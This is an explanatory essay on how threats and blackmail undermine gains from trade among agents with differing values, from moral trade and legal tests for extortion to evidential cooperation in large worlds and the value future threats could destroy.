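# Threats and blackmail as obstacles to gains from trade in large or multiverse-wide populations of agents

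## Trade, threats and very large worlds

Gains from trade are how much better each party to an agreement does, by its own values, than it would have done without the agreement. Economists mostly use the term for goods and money. Philosophers and game theorists also apply it to agents with different moral or political aims, and a few apply it to agents so far apart that no signal can pass between them. Threats endanger these gains. A threat is a commitment to do something the target dislikes unless the target complies, made only because the target might comply. Getting concessions this way is called blackmail or extortion, though blackmail is a narrower offence in law. A successful threat moves value from the target to the threatener. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, value is destroyed.

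### Deals between people who disagree

Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines two movements that will decide what happens to wild nature. Deep ecologists want to keep ecosystems as they are, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to end that suffering, even if it means eliminating most wild habitats. The two are racing to control the first artificial general intelligence, on the assumption that the winner can then impose its values on everything within reach. Each has an even chance of winning. If victory is worth 100 and defeat is worth 0, each side's expected value is 50.

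They could do better by dividing things up. The welfarists might remove about 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care least about, such as insects that no large animal depends on. They would keep some of every kind to preserve diversity, and might replace some of the removed animals with lifelike robots or simulated animals that feel no pain. Tomasik supposes that the ecologists would find this about 60% as good as outright victory, so each side would get 60 for certain instead of a gamble worth 50. The figures are made up, but the reason compromise helps is quite general. The ecologists do not value termites and elephants equally, so the welfarists can get much of what they want while the ecologists lose little, even if neither side sympathizes with the other's cause.

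In *Moral Trade* (*Ethics*, 2015), Ord defines moral trade as any exchange that the parties' moral differences make possible. In one of his cases, Victoria, a vegetarian, agrees to give 1% of her income to fight global poverty if her friend Paul, who cares about poverty and is indifferent to animals, gives up meat. Each makes a small sacrifice for something they consider much more important.

Ord's other main case shows that people can trade even over the issue that divides them. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity, so their gifts would roughly cancel. If both instead give to Oxfam, which they both admire, the balance between the two sides stays about the same and Oxfam gets $2,000. The trade can work even if each donor thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's. Each would then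 value the two opposed gifts together as a $500 gift to their own side, and would prefer giving $2,000 to Oxfam as long as they think a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own side.

Such deals are rare, which Ord attributes mainly to problems of trust. Victoria has to believe that Paul is keeping to his diet and that he would not have given up meat anyway. The second is harder to believe, since Paul himself may not know. Some evidence suggests that people would accept the idea in principle. *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, an early draft by Pelc, reports two survey experiments on a combined 4,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. Large majorities were open to hypothetical deals in which political opponents redirect their donations to a neutral cause, and their main practical worry was whether the other side would be honest. Ord also describes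 real attempts at vote trading. Through websites such as Nader Trader and VotePair, thousands of Americans could offer to swap votes with people in other states around the 2000 and 2004 presidential elections. Repledge, a site meant to match Republican and Democratic donors before the 2012 election, closed before completing a single trade, presumably over unresolved questions of election law.

### What each side can fall back on

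In bargaining theory, the disagreement point is what each party gets if they reach no agreement (Ord calls it the default). The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes from which no party can gain without another losing. The table below takes Tomasik's two movements and adds two further deals, with illustrative figures.

| Outcome | Value to ecologists | Value to welfarists |
|---|---|---|
| Ecologists win outright | 100 | 0 |
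| Deal tilted towards the ecologists | 80 | 35 |
| Balanced deal | 60 | 60 |
| Clumsy deal | 52 | 55 |
| Welfarists win outright | 0 | 100 |
| No deal: a race at even odds | 50 | 50 |

The disagreement point is the race, which gives each side 50. Both sides do better under the clumsy deal, but it lies inside the frontier because both would gain by moving to the balanced deal. The tilted deal lies on the frontier. Moving from it to the balanced deal would give the welfarists 25 more but the ecologists 20 less. The welfarists would still refuse the tilted deal, because it gives them only 35, compared with 50 from racing. Of the outcomes in the table, only the balanced deal is both on the frontier and better for each side than racing, with gains from trade of 10 each.

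If the ecologists instead have a 75% chance of winning the race, the disagreement point becomes 75 for the ecologists and 25 for the welfarists, even though nobody's values have changed and every deal in the table is still available. The ecologists will no longer accept 60, and only the tilted deal, at 80 and 35, is now better for both sides than racing. Tomasik dislikes this consequence but accepts it, since he thinks compromises inevitably give more to whoever would be more likely to win a fight. Because the deal depends on what each side would get if the talks failed, a party can also improve its share without offering anything, by making failure worse for the other side.

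Agents do not always reach a deal that would leave them both better off. Two evenly matched bull seals could split a harem of 100 cows and avoid injury, but they fight instead. Tomasik guesses that this is because the odds may be hard to estimate and each side has a motive to exaggerate its strength. Some agents would also prefer a gamble to an even split. An agent that values a happy brain by the square of its size would rather have an even chance of getting all the matter there is, M, than half of it for certain, because the gamble is worth M²/2 and the certain half is worth (M/2)², or M²/4. Tomasik guesses that such agents are rare. Even they do not need to fight, because they can gamble peacefully. Ord points out that two people who want each other's help but cannot share a project can toss a coin to decide whose project they both work on.

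### Alice's button

The standard small example of a threat in this literature comes from Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios*. Alice and Bob own $10,000 each, and each values every dollar equally. Alice can press a button that wipes out everything Bob owns, but pressing it costs her $500. She tells Bob that she will press it unless he sends her $1,000.

| Outcome | Alice has | Bob has | Total |
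|---|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Alice threatens and Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 | $20,000 |
| Bob refuses and Alice presses the button | $9,500 | $0 | $9,500 |
| Bob refuses and Alice does nothing | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |

Bob's payment transfers $1,000 and wastes nothing, so in these terms the outcome in which he pays is on the Pareto frontier, as is the outcome without a threat. Bob has reason to object to paying, but the two together are no poorer. Only the outcome in which Bob refuses and Alice carries out her threat is off the frontier. It destroys $10,500 in a dispute over $1,000 and leaves both with less than in any other row.

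In the table, pressing the button after Bob has refused costs Alice $500 and gains her nothing, so she would do better to walk away. Her threat therefore works only if Bob believes she would press it anyway, and for that she needs a way to commit herself in advance or a reputation to protect.

If Bob does believe Alice, his choice resembles a trade. Paying leaves him $9,000 better off and her $1,500 better off than if the button were pressed. Baumann observes that extortion and bargaining over gains from trade share this payoff structure, since in both, two parties settle on a price for avoiding an outcome they both dislike. The resemblance ends if the comparison is instead with Alice making no threat, because her gain is then exactly Bob's loss. Whether the payment counts as a gain from trade therefore depends on which comparison is right.

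Threats can also waste value that never shows up in such a table. A person who expects extortion will prepare for it long before anyone makes a demand. Baumann's examples include building up the means to retaliate, forming alliances with other likely victims, and holding wealth in forms that a threatener cannot use, such as knowledge instead of money. These preparations take effort that could have gone elsewhere. Baumann regards extortion as negative-sum, and therefore expects the average agent, who does not know whether it will make or receive threats, to want less of it. But agents may still do nothing to prevent extortion, since each would like the others to do the work.

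Moral trade can itself invite something close to a threat. Ord mentions the person who thinks animals do not matter and starts eating meat in the hope that someone will pay him to stop. Ord is not very worried by this, because he thinks people would stop offering such payments if they came to believe that the offers made things worse. That is a fair reply when the people who pay can remove the incentive by withdrawing their offers, but it does not help Bob, who never offered Alice anything.

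### Agents beyond contact

In the cases so far, everyone could talk, but distance makes that harder. Tomasik considers the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies some 110 million light-years across. Delegates sent as radio signals to a congress at its centre would take up to 55 million years to arrive, and their decisions would take as long to get back. He allows a trillion years before the expansion of space pulls the region apart, which is enough time for roughly 10,000 rounds of talks. Checking that civilizations in distant galaxies had kept their agreements would be harder still, because cheaters could destroy the inspectors. At greater distances, the expansion of space rules out contact altogether.

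There may nevertheless be a great many agents out there. Caspar Oesterheld's 2017 paper *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* gathers reasons from physics to think so. The least exotic is that space may be infinite, which the cosmologist Max Tegmark described in 2003 as the simplest and most popular model. If space is infinite and has much the same contents throughout, anything that has some chance of arising in a region like ours, including minds that think as we do, arises again and again. The cosmological theory of eternal inflation implies many universes with different physical constants. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, all the possible results of a quantum event occur, each in its own branch of reality. Cyclic models, in which the universe expands and collapses repeatedly, would contain civilisations separated by time. Oesterheld uses "multiverse"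 loosely for all of these, including infinite space.

None of these theories is settled. Oesterheld cites polls, which he calls tentative, that put physicists' support for many-worlds between 10% and 50%, and no measurement of limited precision could establish that space is infinite. But the argument needs only very many agents, and any one of the theories would provide them. Oesterheld also argues that even someone who gives a large world a 50% chance should put more weight on it when deciding what to do, because the same decision matters more if many others decide in parallel. He concedes that this reasoning fails for some values. For example, someone who wants to raise average welfare across everything that exists would have more influence in a small universe.

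Oesterheld's answer to what anyone could do about agents they can never reach has become known as evidential cooperation in large worlds, or ECL. He called it multiverse-wide superrationality, after an idea of the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, and he explains it with a version of a game that Hofstadter devised. Twenty people receive the same letter and must reply "C" or "D" without consulting one another. Replying "C" adds $2 to the payoff of each of the other 19 people, while replying "D" adds $5 to one's own. They all care only about their own money, and they all know that they think alike about problems of this kind.

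Replying "D" earns a player $5 more, whatever the others do. Yet if all 20 players reason this way, each gets $5, whereas if all reply "C", each gets 19 × $2, or $38. The argument for "C" is that the players are all working through the same problem in much the same way, so a player who chooses "C" should expect more of the others to choose "C" than if they had chosen "D". Each player's choice is evidence of what the others will choose, even though it doesn't cause their choices. Writers on the subject call this kind of link an acausal connection. It works through predictions of decisions or correlations between them, with no signal or physical influence passing between the agents.

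Suppose that my choosing "C" raises the probability that each other player does so by d. I give up $5 and can expect 19 × $2 × d in return, so "C" is the better choice if d exceeds 5/38, or about 13 percentage points. With a million other players on the same terms, d need only exceed 2.5 in a million, so a large world can make up for a weak correlation. This calculation assumes that one act can benefit all those players at once. That would be unrealistic with dollars, but it is less so if many agents care how things go in general, including in places they will never see.

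Oesterheld extends the game to the multiverse with the example of an agent who wants only to reduce suffering and lives where little suffering remains. It can reduce suffering a bit more, worth 1 by its own values, or help to build a happy and inventive society, worth 100 to distant agents with other aims. Elsewhere, an agent who cares about art and interesting events has filled its world with them but neglected the suffering there, which it could easily relieve. If the two reason alike and each helps the other's cause, both do better by their own values. The agents one helps need not be able to reciprocate, because helping them is evidence that similar agents somewhere are helping one's own cause.

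Many philosophers reject the first step. According to causal decision theory, an agent should consider only what its choice causes, and my letter has no effect on the other 19 replies. Oesterheld grants that no experiment could settle the matter, because the disagreement is about what would have followed from choices that nobody made. People who face the game also don't reliably think alike. When Hofstadter tried it on 20 friends and colleagues, 14 defected and 6 cooperated, and some of the cooperators did so for reasons unrelated to correlation (one flipped a coin).

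DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, raises a doubt that applies even if we accept the reasoning in Hofstadter's game. Agents may correlate much more closely with those who share their values than with those who do not. In Hofstadter's game, no other player shares my aim of adding to my own bank account, but a very large world presumably contains many agents who want just what I want. If they are the ones most likely to decide as I do, then my pursuing our common aim is evidence that they are pursuing it too, and this could be worth more to me than cooperation from agents with other values. Whether ECL recommends cooperation then depends on how the two correlations compare, and nobody has measured either.

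If the proposal holds up, agents who will never meet can gain by taking account of one another, but they might also lose by threatening one another. Alice needed Bob to hear her demand, and agents beyond contact can neither hear a demand nor send $1,000. But they cannot negotiate a bargain either, and according to ECL they can still gain from one another. Oesterheld distinguishes ECL from acausal trade, in which each agent has a model of the other, perhaps from knowing its source code, and cooperates only if the model shows that the other will. A threat is conditional in a similar way, because the harm follows only if the target does not comply.

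## How a threat differs from an offer

An agent that wants to refuse threats but accept trades has to tell the two apart, and the wording of a proposal is little help. The threat "Pay me $1,000 or I will press the button" and the offer "Pay me $1,000 or I will keep the bicycle" both name a price and a consequence of not paying it. The difference must lie in how that consequence compares with some baseline, and philosophers, lawyers and decision theorists disagree about what the baseline should be.

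### Worse off than what?

The most natural way to tell a threat from an offer is to compare the result of refusing with a default, which is what would happen if nobody proposed anything. On this test, a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the target worse off than the default, and an offer if it would not. Alice's proposal is a threat because Bob has $10,000 if she never approaches him, and nothing if he refuses and she presses the button. A proposal to sell someone a bicycle is an offer because a person who declines is no worse off than if the seller had proposed nothing.

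The distinction between a threat and an offer does not depend on fairness. During the American civil rights movement, boycotts cost businesses money until they changed how they treated black people. If the default is that customers keep shopping at those businesses as before, many of the boycotts were extortion, even though their aims were just.

In practice the parties often dispute the default. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Americans assumed that there should be no nuclear missiles in Cuba, while the Soviets assumed that countries could station missiles on their allies' territory, as the United States did in Turkey. Once the American blockade was in place and Soviet ships were on their way, the default looked more like nuclear war, and almost no demand would count as extortion compared with that.

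A negotiator can exploit this uncertainty. He says he would gladly settle, but his president is crazy and will attack unless he gets some concession. The negotiator makes no threat of his own, but presents the attack as the default and asks for help preventing it, so that making the concession seems to benefit everyone.

Even when the facts are clear, it can be unclear which outcome is the default. Suppose one person has all the food and another has all the water, and both will die without a trade. If the default is that both die, any deal that keeps them alive is an offer, even one in which the owner of the water takes nearly everything. If the default is a trade that at least keeps both alive, holding out for more is a threat. Death is an odd default, though, because neither of them would ever let it happen.

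A photographer might sell pictures of an adulterous couple back to them. This looks like blackmail if he followed them around. If they wandered into a shot of something else, he can claim that he is giving up a picture for their sake and charging for the favour. He might also never have planned to blackmail anyone, but work near places where lovers meet because photographers who work elsewhere go out of business.

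One way to settle such cases is to take the normal course of events as the default, as the philosopher Robert Nozick did in part, but this faces two objections. According to *Coercion* (2026), a handout for a university ethics course, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected that a merchant who raises his prices also leaves his customers worse off than they normally are, though he is only making them a poorer offer. The second objection is that the normal course of events can be appalling. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?*, a paper in legal philosophy, describes a slave owner who regularly beats his slave and proposes to stop if the slave does something for him. His proposal counts as an offer under this default because the beatings are normal.

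Nozick's remedy was to count as "expected" both what would normally happen and what morality requires. The slave owner's proposal then becomes a threat, because he ought not to beat anyone. But this works only for people who already agree about what the owner owes the slave, and agents with very different values may not agree.

By the time Bob has to decide, Alice has already made her demand, and he can only pay or lose everything. It is therefore unclear why the outcome in which she never approached him should affect his choice, since he can no longer reach it. One sceptical answer is that "blackmail" is only a name for the feeling that one should not cooperate, which the mind reaches by reasoning it cannot inspect. If so, "never give in to blackmail" is hardly a rule, because it leaves intuition to decide which demands to refuse.

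### What would have happened if no demand were possible

Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, replaces the default with a prediction of what the threatener would do if she could make no threat. Her threat is contrived if she would not do the threatened act in that case, and it is an uncontrived warning if she would do it anyway. Alice's threat is contrived because she would have no reason to spend $500 on ruining Bob if she couldn't demand anything from him.

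Elhauge developed the test for American law and applies it to contracts. Suppose one party threatens to stop performing a contract unless the other accepts new terms. The other party likes the existing contract best, the new terms less and the threatened act least. The threatener likes the new terms best, so the result of the test depends on how she ranks the existing contract and the threatened act.

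| | Threatener's ranking, best first | What happens if she can make no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Contrived threat | New terms, existing contract, threatened act | The contract continues |
| Uncontrived warning | New terms, threatened act, existing contract | She carries out the act |

Silencing a warning hurts both parties, because the act then happens when both would have preferred the new terms. Contrived threats, by contrast, aren't needed to reach worthwhile new terms. If the new terms are worth $500 more to the threatener and cost the other party $300, she can get them by offering a bonus of between $300 and $500. If they cost the other party more than they bring her, the change is wasteful, and people who foresee such changes will demand better terms at the outset and rely less on their contracts. A contrived threat can also fail, and then the threatener either carries it out, which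 hurts both, or backs down after a pointless quarrel. Elhauge concludes that both parties would do better, before they know how things will turn out, if nobody could profit from contrived threats.

A contrived threat need not be a bluff, because the threatener may carry it out to protect her reputation once she has made it. The economist Thomas Schelling counted a statement as a warning if, just before making it, the speaker would have found it in her interest to carry out the act. By that standard, a company could run up debts until breaking its contracts became profitable and then "warn" its customers that it would break them. Elhauge still counts this as a contrived threat, because the company would not have taken on the debts if it could not have used them to make threats.

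The same approach helps with the crazy president. If he would attack whether or not anyone could pay him to stop, his negotiator is giving a warning. If he has cultivated his temper because it wins concessions, the threat is contrived, even though the temper is now real. Elhauge thinks contract law gives little weight to anger because people can easily fake it or work themselves up to it. The drawback is that courts will sometimes treat a sincere warning as a threat.

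The photographer's intentions also stop mattering, because if nobody could sell pictures back to the couples in them, photographers would not work near places where lovers meet, and most of the pictures would not exist. By contrast, a reporter who would have published the story anyway is giving a warning.

A single demand can be part warning and part contrived threat. In one contract law example, a supplier has agreed to sell metal castings for 50 cents each. The price of metal rises, and he refuses to deliver for less than 75 cents. His rivals charge 55 cents, but with a delay of several months. His refusal to deliver at 50 cents may well be a warning, but Elhauge regards the demand for 75 as contrived, because the supplier would have delivered for a much smaller increase.

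The test can also give a different answer from the default test. Elhauge imagines an emergency room doctor who refuses to save Bill Gates's life for less than $1 billion. Gates would die without her, so compared with no treatment, her proposal is an offer. But if she could not make this demand, she would treat him at her usual rate, so her threat is contrived.

This test also fails for the owners of the food and the water. A seller who could not insist on a higher price would accept the lowest price worth his while, and a buyer who could not insist on a lower one would pay the highest price worth hers. By the test's standard, any price in between therefore reflects a contrived threat by each side. Elhauge admits that his test is no use here, and says courts enforce such bargains because both sides are better off with them than without.

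The slave owner case is also awkward because, if he would go on beating the slave regardless, the proposal is a warning by Elhauge's reasoning. Elhauge objects to Nozick's moral standard because forbidding people to announce a wrong they will otherwise commit does not prevent the wrong. He thinks the remedy is a heavier penalty for the wrong itself, which is reasonable where somebody can impose it.

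Applying the test also requires knowing what would have happened in circumstances that did not occur. Most targets of threats never get to check this, but occasionally there is evidence. In 2012 the US Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not make states expand Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, by threatening to withdraw their existing Medicaid funds. Congress could still withhold the new money meant for the expansion. Elhauge sees the threat to withdraw existing funds as contrived and the threat to withhold new money as a warning. He points out that Congress made no move to abolish Medicaid after the ruling.

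### What the target would want others to expect

A third approach, based on the target's reputation, counts a proposal as a threat if the target would be better off if everyone knew that it never agreed to proposals of that kind. If Alice knows that Bob never pays, she gains nothing by threatening him, and he keeps $10,000 instead of $9,000. But if a bicycle seller knows that Bob never buys, the seller goes elsewhere and Bob misses a deal that he wanted.

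The default in which Alice makes no demand matters even though Bob can no longer reach it, because whether she made the demand depended on how she expected him to respond. If she had expected him to refuse, she wouldn't have made it. Expectations also affect what people do long before they make a proposal. A blackmailer who expects payment looks for more secrets, which his targets don't want him to do, while a trader who expects payment stocks more of what his customers want.

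In many cases the answer agrees with Elhauge's. If everyone knows that a customer never yields to contrived threats, she will still get her castings at 55 cents, but if she never accepts any price increase, the supplier may stop delivering. The harder cases involve people who would do harm anyway. Imagine a man who enjoys blowing up cars and asks for $10,000 to spare yours. He would blow it up even if he knew that you never paid, so by this test his proposal is an offer, though few car owners would call it one. And if people pay him, others have a reason to acquire his tastes, or pretend to have them, so that their threats will pass as offers.

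Similarly, suppose a passer-by says he will rescue a drowning child only if the parents pay him $1,000. If he would actually save the child for nothing, parents known never to pay would lose nothing, so he is making a threat. If he would otherwise walk on, he is making an offer. The test therefore treats a callous man more favourably than a decent one who is bluffing, and the parents cannot tell which he is.

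The phrase "proposals of this kind" is also unclear. An agent known to ignore every proposal that names a price would never trade, so it has to sort proposals into kinds first, which is what the test was supposed to do. If the kind includes any price above the seller's minimum, a buyer would do better by being known to refuse such prices, so an ordinary asking price would count as a threat under the test. The owners of the food and the water would each like to be known for refusing anything less than the larger share, but if both succeed, they won't trade and both will die.

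### Lawful to do, unlawful to threaten

Courts have had to decide for centuries which threats to allow. Berman (2011), in *Blackmail*, describes a "threat principle", under which people may threaten to do whatever they are allowed to do. The principle holds in most cases but not in all, and he gives "blackmail" and "extortion" separate meanings to mark the difference.

| | Permissible to threaten | Impermissible to threaten |
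|---|---|---|
| Permissible to do | Bargaining | Blackmail |
| Impermissible to do | Rare cases, such as nuclear deterrence | Extortion |

Suppose an acquaintance learns that a man is cheating on his wife. The acquaintance may lawfully tell her, but commits a crime by asking the husband for $10,000 to keep quiet. Berman points out that this case raises a moral puzzle as well as a legal one. Most people would probably think it morally acceptable to tell the wife, so it is puzzling that threatening to tell her unless the husband pays should be wrong. A threat to reveal that someone is gay raises only the legal puzzle, because revealing it would plausibly be wrong even without a demand for money.

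Ginsburg and Shechtman's *Blackmail* recounts how English judges struggled to distinguish threats from offers in the 1920s and 1930s. A trade association kept a "stop list" of car dealers who undercut its fixed prices, and its members refused to supply anyone on the list. The list was lawful, but a jury convicted an official of the association of blackmail for offering a dealer the choice of paying £250 instead of being listed. One judge objected that a landowner may ask a neighbour for £1,000 in return for not building a house that would spoil the neighbour's view. The House of Lords eventually allowed such demands if they served a legitimate business interest and not just the wish for money. Ginsburg and Shechtman find this test circular, since the question was whether making such threats could be a legitimate business.

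Their own answer is economic. Suppose a blackmailer can uncover a secret for $200 and its owner will pay $300 to keep it hidden. The blackmailer profits by $100, but the $200 he spends produces nothing, because he uncovers the secret only to keep it hidden. If a newspaper would have paid him $200 for the story, letting him take up to $200 from the victim instead would not encourage extra digging. They would therefore penalize threats to do lawful things that use up resources and bring the threatener no material benefit. A neighbour could ask for money not to build a fence as high as he needs for privacy, but he could not demand money by threatening to build it higher. They don't count any pleasure he might take in spite, because a court can hardly measure it.

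This comes close to Elhauge's test, though he adds that the law must also protect outsiders. When a reporter takes money to suppress a story he would otherwise have published, he and his subject both gain, but the public loses the information. If the story concerns a crime, the bargain is void for that reason, even though the reporter made no contrived threat. The legal boundary of blackmail is therefore an imperfect guide for an agent deciding only which demands to refuse.

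### Could agents agree on a ban?

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay on whether groups with different values could reach a very good future by trading, doubts that an imperfect line between threats and offers would be enough for a rule against threats. It argues that an objective line may be very hard to draw, since existing laws on duress, extortion and blackmail do not rule out every threat that could destroy value. In its example, Alice, who does not care about animals, threatens to mistreat a great many of them unless Bob, who does care, gives her resources. Blackmail laws typically concern harm to the victim, but Alice could carry out her threat without harming Bob or his property, even though it would make the world much worse by his values.

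Some laws also rely on a shared sense of what is proper. Under England's Theft Act 1968, which Ginsburg and Shechtman quote, a demand with menaces is not blackmail if the person making it believes that the demand has reasonable grounds and that the menaces are a proper way to back it up. A group with sufficiently strange values might sincerely hold both beliefs about almost any threat.

Forethought also says it is not obvious that a legal system able to prevent such threats would be "mutually agreeable and stable". One likely obstacle is that some agents are better placed to threaten than others. Elhauge's argument that both parties gain from a ban applies while they can still adjust the contract's terms and neither knows how it will turn out. But Alice already has the button, and a ban would cost her the $1,000 she expects from Bob. He could pay her to accept the ban, but then she would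 still profit from the threat.

Keeping the agreement is a separate problem. Elhauge argues that contracting parties cannot solve it with a clause against contrived threats, because penalties for breach that are too weak to deter the threats are also too weak to protect the clause. American law also lets the parties agree later to drop a clause that forbids changes, so a threatener could demand that too. A court is needed to make the threat unprofitable, by refusing to enforce what the threatener extracted. Forethought expects that superintelligent AI could make contracts iron-clad, which might substitute for a court when groups don't share one. But a threatener could use the same technology to bind itself to its threats. Some proposed bargaining rules are meant to avoid the problem by limiting what threateners can gain, without anyone first having to decide which proposals are threats.

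A ban on threats of harm would still leave threats to withhold a benefit. Forethought worries about these less, because Alice can generally put more pressure on Bob by causing a specific harm than by destroying or withholding a comparable good, for the same sacrifice on her part. That advantage could disappear where one party controls something that others cannot do without. According to the essay, the law today usually offers far less protection against threats to withhold large benefits.

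Rescue at sea is an exception. In 1849 three whaling ships came upon a fourth stranded on rocks in the Arctic, with winter approaching, and bought its whale oil for very little. The US Supreme Court later refused to uphold the sale. As Elhauge explains, salvage law already set a rate for such rescues, and the three ships would have been willing to take the oil at that rate. The court could tell that their threat to leave the oil behind was contrived because it could compare the price they paid with the standard rate. Agents trading things that have never had a price would have no such rate for comparison.

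## How much value threats can destroy

Bob could lose at most $10,000 to Alice's button, but groups with different moral views, bargaining over how to use whole galaxies, could lose most of what would make the future worth having. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, which the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse published in August 2025, presents trade between such groups as the most likely route to a very good future, but warns that threats could cancel the benefit.

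### Why so much depends on trade

*No Easy Eutopia*, a companion Forethought essay also by MacAskill and Moorhouse, rates futures on a scale where extinction is 0 and a best feasible future is 1. "Best feasible" means at least as good as the 99.99th percentile of the ways things could go. A future worth 0.5 is as good as a coin toss between extinction and a best feasible future. They call any future worth more than 0.5 "mostly great".

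They argue that few futures meet this standard on most plausible moral views, and they doubt that most people will come to agree on the right view and act on it. Trade could make up for the lack of agreement. Suppose most people want a "common-sense utopia" of happy, free people living on or near Earth, while a minority are total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the minority the roughly 20 billion other galaxies within reach. Each group would get nearly everything it wants. Some groups would not need to divide resources. For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom could build one society whose members have both.

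The gains from trade shrink when both sides want as many resources as possible and have exacting, incompatible ideas about how to use them. Two people who agree that worship matters but worship different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. In their summary *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) list this as the first of three challenges to the idea that trade could lead to a near-best future. The second is threats, which could leave the future worse than extinction. The third is that something may block trade, such as a majority that bans what minorities value most.

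### Losing by refusing and losing by paying

When Alice threatens to mistreat animals unless Bob pays her, Bob can lose in two ways. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. If he pays, the animals are safe, but Alice spends his resources on things he does not value. Either way, Forethought observes, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

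Giving in to a threat can also destroy value. In the button example, Bob's payment wasted nothing because he and Alice valued dollars equally, but groups with different values have no such common currency. Suppose Bob gives Alice a galaxy that he would have filled with flourishing animals, and she fills it with shrines to herself. The galaxy is then a total loss by Bob's values, and if his values are the right ones, it is a loss to the world as well.

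Suppose Bob's group starts with 10% of all resources and would use them perfectly, and that nobody else makes anything the group cares about. By the group's values, the future is worth 0.10. If threats induce the group to hand over 80% of its resources, the future is worth only 0.02, so 80% of the value is lost even though nobody has carried out a threat.

This kind of loss falls hardest on people who won't make threats. Agents willing to threaten can recover some of their losses by extorting others, and may deter threateners by threatening to retaliate, while agents unwilling to do so can only comply or refuse. Forethought suggests that people with the correct moral view may be less likely to threaten others, and so could lose most of their resources even if nobody carries out a threat.

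The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed a more general form of this worry in a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?* He points out that agents with good values can be at a disadvantage if those values stop them from copying a rival's strategy, as moral constraints might. Some writers on the long-term future assume that such agents have no inherent disadvantage, because they can copy any strategy that works. For example, a utilitarian competing with a machine that wants only paperclips could do everything the machine does until the end, and then make happy minds instead. Extortion is a plausible exception, since an agent that thinks it wrong to threaten torture cannot copy a rival that does so.

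Bob may be at a disadvantage even if he has no such scruples. Alice gives up little by mistreating animals because she does not care about them. But if she most fears her own suffering, and Bob objects to anyone's suffering, carrying out a counter-threat would cause something he objects to.

Carlsmith also separates competition that leaves everyone worse off, such as an arms race, from competition that agents with good values lose. Executed threats mostly resemble the first kind, which everyone has a reason to coordinate against. Successful extortion resembles the second, which the winners have no reason to prevent. Alice would welcome an arrangement that spared her from carrying out her threat, as long as Bob still gave in. Agents may therefore find it easier to agree on ways to avoid executing threats than on ways to stop extorters from gaining.

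### The arithmetic of executed threats

Forethought gives two examples of the damage executed threats could do. Both suppose that these threats use 1% of all resources and do as much harm as those resources can do. If bads and goods weigh equally, the future loses only 2 percentage points of its value. If bads weigh 100 times as much as goods, the future's value is certainly negative.

The essay gives no general formula, but one can be reconstructed from these cases. Let t be the share of resources that goes to worst-case executed threats, and let w be how heavily the resulting bads weigh against the goods that the same resources could have produced. If the remaining resources go to the best possible use, then

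value = (1 − t) − wt = 1 − (1 + w)t.

The future is no better than extinction once t reaches 1/(1 + w), and it stops being mostly great at half that share. If t is 1% and w is 1, the value is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. Half of the lost 0.02 is the good that the resources no longer do, and the other half is the harm they do instead. If t is still 1% but w is 100, the value is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, because 1% is slightly more than the break-even share of 1/101.

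| Weight of bads (w) | Value if 1% of resources go to executed threats | Share at which the future stops being mostly great | Share at which it is no better than extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 25% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.89 | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| 100 | −0.01 | 0.50% | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | −9.01 | 0.05% | 0.10% |

The weight w can be high for moral or physical reasons. Some people think that suffering counts for more than an equal amount of happiness. Some bads may also take far fewer resources to create than the goods that would make up for them. These factors multiply, so if suffering counts ten times as much as happiness and takes a tenth of the resources to produce, w is 100.

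The formula optimistically assumes that everyone else uses their resources perfectly. MacAskill's best guess, in the summary he wrote with Moorhouse, is that the future has an expected value of about 5–10% if humanity survives. If the remaining resources do only 5% as much good as they could, the value is 0.05(1 − t) − wt. Even if bads and goods weigh equally, the future is then no better than extinction once executed threats take up about 4.8% of resources, compared with the earlier figure of 50%. If bads weigh 100 times as much, the break-even share is about 0.05%.

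Executed threats would probably also fall short of the worst case, but perhaps not by as much. Alice gets the most leverage for her resources by choosing the harm that Bob minds most, so she has a reason to search for it. Hardly anyone except Bob and those who share his values has a similar reason to search for what he would like best.

### Which moral views survive a few executed threats

The formula applies to views on which value is linear in resources, so that twice the resources, equally well used, make the future twice as good. Linear views have no upper limit on value, and they can seem fanatical. On these views, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and a 99.999% chance of extinction is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia, because the utopia uses only one solar system.

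People who reject that conclusion may prefer a view that is bounded above, so that no possible world can exceed some fixed amount of value. The bound has to apply to the difference humanity makes. If it applied to the whole universe, humanity's contribution would be such a small part of the total that value would still be practically linear in our resources. With a low enough bound, a small fraction of all resources would be enough to achieve nearly all possible value. A few executed threats might therefore destroy little value on a bounded view, but this depends on how the view combines goods and bads.

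A view that aggregates jointly subtracts the bads from the goods and applies the bounded scale to the difference. A view that aggregates separately applies the scale to the goods and to the bads, then adds the two results. Forethought compares a world containing 10 units of good and 1 of bad with a world containing 5 units of good and no bads. For illustration, let x units of good be worth x/(1 + x), which approaches 1 but never reaches it, and let x units of bad be worth −x/(1 + x). The world without bads is worth 5/6, or about 0.83, on either method. The mixed world is worth 9/10 if we aggregate jointly, but only 10/11 − 1/2, or about 0.41, if we aggregate separately.

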